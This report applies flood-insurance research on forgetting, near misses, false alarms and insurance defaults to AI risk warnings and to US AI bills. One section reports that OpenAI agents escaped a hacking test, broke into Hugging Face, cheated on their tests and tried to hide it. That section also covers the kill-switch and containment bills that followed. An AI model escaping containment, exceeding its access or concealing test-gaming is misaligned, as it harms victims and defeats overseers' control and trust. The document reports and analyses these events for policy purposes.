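A 30-year figure is useful to someone who expects to stay in a house for 30 years, and most people cannot easily calculate it themselves. But it can also mislead them into thinking the yearly risk is higher than it is. Chaudhry and colleagues tested for this in the flood-prone counties by showing some participants both figures. Averaged over all rounds, these participants bought insurance 3 percentage points more often than those who saw only the yearly figure, and 2.2 points less often than those who saw only the 30-year figure. If these estimates are right, a little under half of the 30-year figure's effect came from people misreading it, and the rest remained when they saw both figures. The estimates are uncertain because an earlier analysis of the same 745 people found no clear difference.

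In the third experiment, some participants were offered insurance at nearly three times the expected loss. Fewer of them bought it, but the 30-year figure still raised purchases by about 13 percentage points, as much as it did at the fair price. The figure therefore made people more likely to buy insurance without helping them tell good insurance from bad.

A fairer message would state the cost over the same period as the risk. For the homeowner with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 flood, the $800 policy costs $24,000 over 30 years, against an expected loss of $30,000. The policy is still worth buying, but putting "$800 a year" next to "a 26% chance of a flood" makes it look like a much better deal than it is. The $5,000 policy would cost $150,000 over the same period, which is more than the damage from a single flood. Few people who saw that figure would want the policy.

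Photographs and worst-case scenarios can also inform people, since many think about how unlikely a flood is and not about what it would do to their home. They mislead when they show damage far worse than the viewer is likely to suffer, or when they lead viewers to ignore the probability. A flood photograph records a real event, but any image of an AI catastrophe is fiction, so how much it frightens people depends on the artist's skill and not on the evidence. It is more honest to use pictures and accounts of real incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, as long as the message does not imply that a hack proves extinction is likely.

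Trippenbach and colleagues recommend a different kind of reframing, in which campaigners talk to the public about jobs and children and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. Safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability could serve both purposes. The researchers concede that such a campaign might get no further than narrower measures, such as parental controls on chatbots. A campaigner can honestly ask for independent audits because AI threatens children, if they believe that it does and that audits would help. Hiding the aim of preventing extinction from supporters who would object to it would be manipulative. It would also be risky, because supporters who joined to protect their jobs could leave once their jobs were protected.

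## Forgetting, near misses and false alarms

The flood experiments in the previous section fitted 15 years into a single sitting. Outside the laboratory, decades can pass between floods. During that time, people forget past disasters, take lucky escapes as proof that they are safe, and lose faith in forecasters who warned of disasters that never came.

### How long a flood keeps people insured

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, measured how long Americans keep protecting themselves after a flood. He used community-level data on federal flood insurance policies and on floods between 1990 and 2007 that the president declared disasters. In communities hit by a flood, policies per person rose 8% that year and were 9% above their original level a year later. The number then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the level before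 the flood.

Even at its peak, the increase in coverage was small. If 10% of households had insurance before the flood, a 9% rise would take the share to only 10.9%, and nearly everyone who was uninsured would remain so.

A single flood should not change anyone's estimate much, because most American communities have decades of flood records. Suppose a town has flooded in five of the past 50 years. Someone who knows the whole record puts the yearly chance at 10%, and another flood this year raises it to 6 in 51, or about 12%. Someone who remembers only the past five years, all of them dry, puts the chance at zero before the flood, 20% just after it and zero again five years later. The rise and fall in insurance looks much more like the second person's estimates than the first's.

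Gallagher could not tell whether policies decline because residents forget the flood or because newcomers who never saw it replace them. The number of policies fell quickly in growing communities and hardly at all in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers matter. But counties with many new arrivals did not differ clearly from counties with few. The government also requires many flood victims who accept disaster aid to buy insurance, so some of the rise after a flood may not reflect learning. The economist Carolyn Kousky argued in 2017 that this rule accounts for much of the increase after hurricanes.

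People also bought more insurance in places that had not flooded but shared a television market with a place that had, which the rule cannot explain. Their response was about a third as large as in flooded places and lasted six years. It was just as strong when the flooded community's flood history was very different from their own, so the news did not help them judge whether it applied to them.

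Later data show a similar pattern. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2024) found that where flood insurance is voluntary, take-up rose by 7% in the year after a flood disaster. The effect was gone after five years, or sooner in states away from the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. A flood had a substantially larger effect if there had been another the year before.

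Many households drop their flood insurance within a few years of buying it. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, followed the 841,000 policies that began in 2001 and found that 73% were still in force after one year, 49% after two and 20% after eight. Moving explains only part of this decline. A policy ends when its owner moves, but fewer than one in six Americans had moved in the past year, and the typical household stayed in its home for five or six years. People in high-risk areas dropped their policies about as quickly as people elsewhere, even though many of them had mortgages that required insurance.

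Hurricane Katrina persuaded more people to buy insurance, but they did not keep it any longer than earlier buyers had. The number of policies in force rose by 14.3% in 2006, the year after the storm, at least three times the usual growth. After three years, 48% of the policies that started in 2006 were still in force, compared with 53% to 57% of those that started in the previous three years.

A minority of households do keep their flood insurance for years. Resources' *Who holds on to their flood insurance* reports that close to 30% of the single-family policies in force in 2012 were more than six years old. The two sets of figures are compatible, because a count taken on one day includes nearly all the long-lasting policies but misses many short-lived ones.

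People also change their minds about insurance for reasons other than forgetting. In *Insuring against catastrophic risks*, Kunreuther, Botzen and colleagues returned to the ten-period hurricane game that 1,346 Floridians had played. The game was too short for anyone to forget a loss, and the researchers had told everyone that the risk never changed, but 31% of the players switched between being insured and uninsured at least once. Most of the uninsured players who were very unhappy after a hurricane bought cover for the next period. A few insured players dropped their cover after several periods without a loss, apparently because they felt they had wasted their premiums.

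### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have been a disaster but was not, partly by luck. It often reassures people, although it should worry them because it shows that the danger is real.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study risk and decision-making, showed this in 2008 with a game about a Mars rover. Players had to decide whether to drive on through a probable sandstorm that had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Among players who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed, about three-quarters drove on, compared with 13% of those who knew nothing about earlier storms.

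With Matthew Cronin, they found the same effect for hurricanes in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011). In the first experiment, people who read that a home had escaped damage in the past by chance were less likely to buy flood insurance, whether they were members of the general public or people with a particular interest in risk and disasters. In the second, the researchers told participants the probability of damage, which they varied, and asked them to decide whether to evacuate. Past escapes still made people more willing to stay, even though they did not need to infer the odds from past storms.

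Surviving a storm can be evidence of safety. Suppose a new resident thinks the chance that a hurricane would wreck their house if it hit is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, which averages 30%. If a hurricane hits the house and does no damage, the lower figure becomes more plausible and the average falls to about 24%. But if the hurricane turns away offshore, it hasn't tested the house, so it would be a mistake to lower the estimate from 30%.

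*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) showed that the details of a near miss can reverse its effect on how much risk people take. People who read that earlier storms had done no harm saw a disaster that did not happen, and took more risks. They were more willing to protect themselves if they read that a tree had crushed a neighbour's car but left their own home untouched, which they saw as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, booking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

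People are more likely to adopt the second reading when they can see how the harm would have come about. The crushed car makes it easy to imagine someone sitting in it. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley reported a similar pattern in 2016 among American airlines, which improved their safety after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after incidents that gave no clear sign of serious danger. Their data come from real companies between 1990 and 2007, so they are a useful check on experiments in which people only imagined a storm.

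The remedy is to ask after every near miss what would have made it end badly. If a change in wind direction would have been enough, the near miss is no reason to be less careful.

### The Hugging Face breach and Congress

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. Chris Painter, the president of METR, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents had also found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it.

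This was an actual intrusion for Hugging Face and a near miss for everyone else, because more capable agents or a more sensitive target could have meant much greater harm. It is hard to say how near a miss it was, because nobody knows how much more capable the agents would have had to be to cause a catastrophe. Meteorologists, by contrast, can estimate what Hurricane Ike would have done to Galveston if it had landed a little further down the coast.

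The breach had a named victim and a detailed public account, much like the neighbour's crushed car, so going by the near-miss research, we would expect alarm. Most people who spoke about it publicly were alarmed. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots," and added that next time "we may not be so lucky." OpenAI called the incident a warning about the risks of more capable AI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). Bill Gates was less worried. According to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026), he said that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism.

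Congress reacted quickly at first:

- **23 July.** Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. It would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the means to slow them or shut them down, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*.
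- **24 August.** Representative Suhas Subramanyam was seeking to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on AI oversight, and wanted a committee to take it up in September (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).
- **3 September.** Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, also in the House. It would give a federal standards agency a year to write security standards for AI agents, which most organisations could then choose whether to follow, as Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, explains.
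- **10 September.** Two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models.
- **30 September.** Hawley's subcommittee held the hearing at which Painter and Hobbhahn testified. Sam Altman declined to appear.

By then a quick law had become unlikely. In mid-September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. The same month, the Senate blocked a bill from the Republican John Kennedy that would have required a shutdown mechanism.

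None of these bills had become law by late November. The Kill Switch bill was still in committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu's prospects had improved because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November and will take control of the House in January.

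Attention therefore lasted four months, but new events kept reviving it. Coxon's resignation, the midterm campaign and a run of computer outages in November all brought AI back into the news. The Trump administration said the outages were unconnected and an investigation had ruled out a cyberattack, but Giella describes them as adding to public concern. It is impossible to tell how long interest in the breach would have lasted without these events. Four months is also too short to show the kind of forgetting that Gallagher found, since flood insurance was still near its peak a year after the flood.

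Other factors have so far kept Congress from passing a law. It has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards for it, but ABC News reports that Congress has done little since. Some senators at the September hearing also feared that restrictions would let China overtake the US. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted this, asking why China's government, which controls the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

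The Kill Switch bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it, because it covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Residents of the Texas coast made a similar mistake before Hurricane Ike, when they prepared for wind rather than flooding from the sea. Subramanyam's proposal on containment appears to address what went wrong more directly.

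If interest in AI agents fades as interest in floods does, Congress has a few years at most to act. A homeowner frightened by a flood can buy insurance in an afternoon, but passing a law takes much longer, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would then allow another year for writing standards. A law stays in force after people stop thinking about the event that led to it, though, whereas a flood policy lapses unless somebody renews it.

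### Why sound warnings are usually false alarms

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen. When protection costs much less than the loss it would prevent, a good forecaster will issue many false alarms.

Suppose a shopkeeper can spend $5,000 on flood barriers and staff time before a storm, preventing $100,000 of damage if a flood comes. The shopkeeper receives 100 warnings over the years, each with a 6% chance of a flood. If six floods come, as expected, acting on every warning costs $500,000 and prevents $600,000 of damage. The shopkeeper ends up $100,000 ahead, although 94 of the 100 warnings were false alarms.

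In general, if protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worth buying whenever the probability p satisfies

p × L > C, or p > C / L

Here C / L is 5%, so it is right to act when the chance of a flood is just over 5%, even though almost 95% of the time no flood will come. If an agency warns whenever the chance passes 5%, somewhat fewer than 95% of its warnings will be false alarms, because some will be for floods that are more likely.

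About three in four tornado warnings in the US are false alarms. That rate is easy to justify if you compare the harm of a false alarm with that of a missed tornado, since half an hour in a basement is far less bad than death. Forecasters could reasonably warn even when a tornado is much less likely, provided people kept responding.

The evidence on whether false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that otherwise similar tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly the typical difference between an area and the average, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The likely reason is that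 people in those areas take shelter less often, but the study did not observe what people did.

Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern US and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people there took protective action. Residents also overestimated how accurate warnings were. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although they did not perceive more false alarms. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether South Carolina residents evacuated for the next hurricane.

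False alarms may have mattered less in South Carolina because evacuating for a hurricane is a slower decision than running to a basement, and people have days to check the forecast themselves. For tornadoes, false alarms seem more likely than not to increase deaths, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Even at the highest estimate, the effect would be a reason to avoid careless warnings and be open about the odds, not to keep quiet about a serious risk. In a 2015 experiment about icy roads, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that slightly reducing false alarms made little difference to whether people followed advice, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved their decisions.

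Listeners can fairly lose trust in a forecaster who exaggerates, but exaggeration takes many warnings to detect. Suppose two forecasters both warn of a 5% chance of disaster each time, but the true chance is 5% for one and only 0.5% for the other. If we don't know which forecaster we are listening to, 20 false alarms in a row favour the hypothesis that it is the exaggerator by only about 2.5 to 1 (0.995^20 / 0.95^20), which isn't conclusive. After 60 in a row, the ratio is 16 to 1. People who warn of AI catastrophe will never accumulate that many warnings, though tornado forecasters do so quickly.

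### GPT-2

Sceptics of AI warnings often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. OpenAI announced the model, which wrote unusually fluent text, in February 2019 but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-2 was weak by the standards of 2026, and OpenAI's caution now looks quaint.

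It is less clear whether holding back the full model was a mistake. OpenAI said it was unsure about the danger, rather than predicting a disaster, and presented the gradual release as an experiment. The drawback was a nine-month delay for people who wanted the full model, so even a small chance of serious misuse could have justified it. The worry was not foolish either, since propagandists and spammers later used more capable language models to write their material.

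The GPT-2 episode is also poor evidence about today's warnings. A quiet hurricane season is some evidence about the next one because the hazard is much the same every year. AI systems change greatly from one generation to the next, so the harmlessness of a model that could barely stay on one subject for a page is a poor guide to the risk from agents that can break into a company's network. The episode is still a reason for developers to say exactly which harm they fear from which model. Readers can then check that claim and, if it proves wrong, need not dismiss every later warning.

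### Y2K, PHP and the prevention paradox

If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning looks like a false alarm. Many people call this the prevention paradox, though the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the term to describe how a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person in it.

The standard example is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on finding and fixing the faults. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had invented the danger.

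The Y2K faults were real, and some were not fixed in time. A ground system that processed data from American spy satellites failed for several days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Even so, the economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending on preparation was wasted, because countries and small organisations that had done little to prepare also had few serious problems. Defenders of the spending reply that these countries and organisations relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already repaired. Both sides are probably partly right, since the essential systems needed fixing in advance but many minor ones could have waited until they failed.

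The right way to tell a successful defence from a false alarm is to compare, as Quiggin does, those who protected themselves with those who did not. If the unprotected suffered, the warning was sound. It may have been exaggerated if they came to no harm, unless other people's precautions protected them too.

A recent warning about software is a cleaner comparison. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws with the help of AI models from OpenAI and Google. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would attack websites before they could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others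 temporarily limited access to their sites.

Five days later nobody had reported mass attacks. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports, however, that attackers had broken into decoy servers one researcher had left vulnerable. Without that evidence, the alarm could have looked foolish. The decoys provided a comparison, as the unprepared countries did in the argument over Y2K. They showed that the danger to unprotected sites was real, but not how many sites would have suffered without the fixes.

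The PHP warning was easy to heed because experts could demonstrate the flaws, a fix was ready and easy to install, and each website's owner gained directly from installing it. The danger was also days away. A warning of AI catastrophe currently has none of these advantages, so the response to the PHP warning is weak evidence that institutions would act as promptly on one about AI.

We can't observe whether an AI catastrophe would have happened without safeguards. The closest substitute is to test an AI system in a sealed environment with its safeguards off. If it attempts something dangerous, researchers can show that the safeguards serve a purpose even when nothing goes wrong in public. These tests need strong containment, because the Hugging Face breach began in a test of what AI agents could do.

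## Inertia, imitation and protection by default

The owners of PHP websites had to install the emergency fix themselves, and most homeowners have to arrange their own flood insurance. Two of the six biases that Meyer and Kunreuther list can stop people from taking such steps. Inertia keeps them with their current arrangement, and herding leads them to copy neighbours who have done nothing. An insurer or a government can use inertia to protect people by making cover the default, so that they have to act only to decline it.

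### Why people keep the default

One explanation is that keeping the default saves effort. An owner may put off buying insurance for years because it means comparing policies and filling in a form, but would be just as slow to cancel a policy already in force.

People may also take the default as advice. If an insurer includes flood cover as standard, customers may assume the insurer has reason to think they need it.

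The other common explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. An owner without flood cover sees the premium as a loss, while an owner who already has cover is more likely to see cancelling it as the loss.

How well a default works should depend on why people stick with it. If they do so mainly to avoid effort, the default should lose much of its power when they can leave it with one click. If they treat it as advice, it should work badly for an insurer they distrust. If they are loss averse, the wording should matter, because offering a discount for giving up cover draws attention to the money they would save.

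Defaults can have a large effect on what insurance people actually buy. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose whether their car insurance included the right to sue for pain and suffering after an accident. The standard policy excluded this right in New Jersey and included it in Pennsylvania. Eric Johnson and colleagues reported in 1993 that about 20% of New Jersey drivers paid to add the right, while about 75% of Pennsylvania drivers kept it. The states differ in other ways, but probably not enough to explain a gap of 55 percentage points.

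### A test on Dutch and British homeowners

Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2021), in *Default options and insurance demand*, tested a default for flood insurance on 599 homeowners in the Netherlands and 588 in the UK. Participants imagined moving into a house with a 1 in 1,250 chance of flooding each year and no prospect of government compensation. In the Dutch version, flood cover cost €64 a year, which equals the expected loss if a flood does €80,000 of damage. Half of the participants, chosen at random, started with a policy against fire and burglary and could add flood cover. The other half started with a policy that already included flood cover and could remove it. Both groups saw the price with and without flood cover.

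In the Netherlands, the opt-out version raised the share who insured by 17 to 18 percentage points. Overall, 61% of the Dutch participants insured, which implies a rise from about 52% to about 70%. The default had no overall effect in the UK, where about 83% insured under either version.

Experience seems to explain the difference. Only 2% of the Dutch participants had been through a flood at home and 2% said they had flood insurance, compared with 9% and 39% of the British participants. The default worked on British participants who had no experience of either flooding or flood insurance. Among those who also did not like taking risks, it raised purchases by 10 to 12 percentage points. But British participants who had been through a flood were less likely to end up insured if they had to opt out. Robinson and colleagues suggest that these people already knew what they wanted and resented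 the pressure.

The evidence that defaults can backfire is thin, because only about 50 of the British participants had been through a flood. The results for people who already had insurance are also hard to interpret. Participants reported whether they had it after making their choice, and more people in the opt-out group said they did, so the default may have influenced their answers.

The Dutch results give some support to loss aversion. Participants who had to opt out expected more regret if a flood came and they had no cover, and they were less likely to think the premium too high. These two attitudes accounted for about a third of the default's effect. But the researchers measured them after the choice, so some participants may have been justifying their decision. Effort looks less important, since adding and removing cover were equally easy in the survey. The default also had about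 the same effect on people who found the decision easy as on those who found it hard. The study did not test whether people took the default as advice.

### An insurer's $35 add-on

Nobody in the Dutch and British survey spent real money. The best evidence from actual customers comes from The Flood Insurance Agency, a private American insurer that sold an add-on called FloodReady for $35 a year. FloodReady covered up to $10,000 of the extra cost of rebuilding with water-resistant materials after a flood. In *Encouraging Resiliency With Auto-Enrollment in Supplemental Flood Insurance Coverage*, Conell-Price (2021) describes a study, done with Howard Kunreuther and Carolyn Kousky, of FloodReady sales.

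From June 2019 to February 2020, the insurer included the add-on by default for 30% of applicants, who could remove it. The other 70% had to ask for it. The researchers estimate that the default raised take-up from 12% to 35%. This 23-percentage-point increase is four times the gain in the experiment that stated flood risk over 30 years to people in flood-prone counties, although that experiment offered a full flood policy and used mostly hypothetical money.

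The insurer assigned the default by region and date of application, not at random, so something else that changed in those regions could have raised sales. But the researchers found similar take-up in both regions among applications from April 2018 to April 2019, when everyone had to opt in. Sales then jumped in each region when the default was in use. Any other cause would have had to appear at the same times in the same places, so the default very probably explains most of the increase.

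Even so, about two-thirds of the customers who got FloodReady by default removed it. All of them were already buying flood insurance, so the study does not show whether a default would persuade someone who has none.

Whether customers benefited from keeping the add-on depends on their flood risk. The $35 price equals the expected payout if the yearly chance of a flood that uses the full $10,000 is 0.35%. The add-on would be a bargain for an owner with a 1% chance of such a flood, since the expected payout is $100. For someone on high ground it might be a waste, and the default would make them more likely to buy it anyway. Robinson and colleagues propose research on "smart defaults", which would include flood cover automatically only for some homes, based on facts such as their height and distance from the nearest river.

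FloodReady also avoids the hardest problem, paying for protection before a flood. Conell-Price reports that even modest changes to an average home, such as replacing its building materials with flood-resistant ones, cost upwards of $9,000, while 47% of American households would struggle with an unexpected bill of $400. A default can get people to keep a small charge they barely notice, but it doesn't help them afford a large upfront expense.

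### Earthquake cover in Canada

Improving a product can increase purchases more than making it the default does. In *The Impact of a Government Risk Pool and an Opt-Out Framing*, Kunreuther, Conell-Price and colleagues (2021) ran an online experiment on earthquake insurance with homeowners in Quebec and British Columbia. Participants were offered either the current private plan, a private plan with a high deductible, or a proposed pool in which the government would share the risk with insurers. Some had to choose to buy the cover, while others had it by default and would get a discount for giving it up.

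Offering the pool instead of the current private plan raised the likelihood of buying by 151%. For the same plan, the opt-out version multiplied that likelihood by more than 1.6. In a later analysis by the team, which compared pools with different levels of government cover, the pool's effect was an odds ratio of 2.7 or more in both provinces.

If 30% of people would buy the current plan, an odds ratio of 2.7 would raise that share to about 54%, which is 1.8 times as many buyers, not 2.7 times. The odds of buying start at 30 to 70, or 0.43, and multiplying them by 2.7 gives 1.16. If the 1.6 for the opt-out version is also an odds ratio, it would raise that 30% to about 41%.

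In a memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, Koeppl (2026) proposes a public scheme to back insurers against very large losses. Insurance contracts would include disaster cover by default, and owners who opted out might have to give up federal disaster relief. The scheme would cover all large natural disasters so that it could include every region of Canada. Koeppl also wants premiums to reflect risk, so that owners still have a reason to reduce it.

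Koeppl's proposal goes beyond a default because owners who opted out would be penalized by losing disaster relief. The penalty would work only if owners believed the government would refuse to help them after a disaster.

### Flood cover that people don't know they have

Including flood cover by default may raise the share of homeowners who have it across a whole country. In the UK it comes with standard home insurance, and about 95% of homeowners have it. Very few Dutch homeowners do, as they have to buy it separately from a private insurer that began offering it in 2016.

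In the survey by Robinson and colleagues, only 39% of British homeowners said they had flood insurance. If the sample was typical, more than half of the people with cover did not know they had it. A default can therefore protect people who have never heeded or even heard a warning.

The default explains only part of the gap between the two countries, because British mortgage lenders have long required flood cover and a national scheme now subsidises premiums for high-risk homes. The UK has also had several damaging floods in recent years, whereas the last large one in the Netherlands was in 1953.

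With automatic cover, though, someone who does not know that their policy covers floods may also not know that their house could flood, and so has little reason to move the boiler upstairs. ICLR, a Canadian institute that studies disaster losses, notes that relocating or raising a home at extreme risk may be better than insuring it (ICLR, 2024).

### Copying the neighbours

Copying a neighbour can be sensible, because the neighbour may know something. But if most of the owners of 50 uninsured houses on a street copied each other, their choices are weaker evidence that insurance is a waste of money than 50 separate judgements would be.

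Kunreuther and his colleagues surveyed American homeowners in the 1970s and found that knowing someone who had bought insurance was one of the better predictors of having it. People may have been imitating those they knew, but the pattern could also arise because neighbours live near the same river or use the same insurance agent.

In *All by myself?*, Mol, Botzen and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that telling homeowners what other people did changed how much they invested in flood protection in an online game. Such messages should help if people copy others who protect themselves. The experiment included 1,805 homeowners in two European countries. Two groups read differently worded versions of the message, a third only had to state what they thought others would do, and a fourth made the decision without either prompt.

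The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a big effect. But the messages described strangers in a game, and seeing a neighbour raise their house on stilts may be more persuasive. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using such messages than against the existence of herding.

Campaigners on AI use a similar message when they tell voters that most Americans want AI companies to meet safety standards. The flood experiment gives little reason to expect that this message alone will make anyone act. AI companies also watch each other closely, but a company that releases a model early because its rivals have done so may be responding to an incentive, the fear of losing customers, rather than herding.

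### The default in American AI bills

In AI regulation, the default is what happens to a new model when regulators do nothing. A law can let companies release models unless the government blocks them, or forbid release until the government approves it, as the US does with new medicines.

Under federal law, American companies can currently release a model unless someone stops them. Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call in June 2026 that President Trump had signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of the most advanced new models, but the reviews are voluntary.

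The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main AI safety bill in Congress, would keep the same default. Large developers would have to file a disclosure statement to operate, but the statement covers their address, owners and contacts, not whether a model is safe. Developers would have to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed evaluator to report on their safety practices at least every six months. None of these steps requires the government to approve a model.

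The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wanted to avoid delaying innovation. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), his Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, says the bill protects the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive".

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe the bill. It has the same default as the FRONTIER Act but would make a model harder to block.

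| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| If the government does nothing | The company can release the model | The company can release the model |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce, by order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| When the block starts | When the developer receives the order | When the court grants it |
| Size of the danger | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
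| Independent evaluators | Need a licence | Register and certify themselves |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without advance notice if the danger was too imminent to allow it. The order would lapse within 45 days unless the Secretary issued a final order, which would lapse after 90 days unless renewed. So if the government blocked a model and then took no further action, the model would eventually be allowed to return.

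Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim reports that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

According to Hashim, the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That criticism also applies in part to the FRONTIER Act. The act's emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe, and the act would also override state laws on catastrophic AI risks.

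One argument for involving a court is that a Secretary of Commerce could use emergency orders to punish a company for political reasons. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft bill to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. He also thinks the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape containment are better than the FRONTIER Act's. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

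The FRONTIER Act would still protect better if the government wanted to act quickly, but the two bills would have the same result if it did not want to act. The Secretary of Commerce works for President Trump, who has said that the risk of extinction does not concern him. Only a rule requiring approval before release would keep a dangerous model off the market when officials did nothing.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed that bill as pending in a House committee. That month, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that insiders thought only a different bill, which senators from both parties were still preparing, had a chance before 2027.

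### What an approval rule would cost

Requiring approval would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. Suppose one new model in 200 would do $50 billion of damage before anyone could block it, and a review before release would catch half of these. The review would prevent an average of $125 million of damage per model (0.005 × 0.5 × $50 billion). If the delay cost society $100 million per model, the review would be worth it. If only one model in 1,000 were that dangerous, the benefit would fall to $25 million, less than the cost of the delay.

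These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the calculation shows that the best default depends on how likely a model is to be dangerous, which is what people arguing about AI disagree on. It also depends on whether a release can be undone. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), no order can retrieve the copies other people have downloaded.

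### Companies with a reason to opt out

Researchers have tested these insurance defaults on households, not on companies with much to gain from opting out. A homeowner who removed FloodReady saved $35 a year, whereas an AI company that avoided a safety rule could gain billions of dollars.

Some evidence suggests that defaults have less effect on people who know what they want. Robinson and colleagues cite a study in which a default for offsetting carbon emissions had no influence on environmental economists at a conference. They also cite an experiment on health insurance in which the effect of the default faded as people repeated the decision. An AI company has expert staff and decides whether to release each new model, so a default safety measure that it could easily decline would probably achieve little.

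A law that required approval would not give companies that option, so its success would depend on enforcement rather than inertia. Companies could still lobby against the law, challenge it in court or look for gaps in it. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Regulators could raise that threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less computing would not be covered.

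The household results are more likely to apply to people who use AI agents at home or in a small business. If developers turned on agents' spending limits and activity logs by default, many users might leave them on because they would gain little by turning them off. But most of the insurer's customers removed a $35 add-on, so developers should not expect a default to work on everyone, even when the stakes are small.

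## Short horizons and long-term contracts

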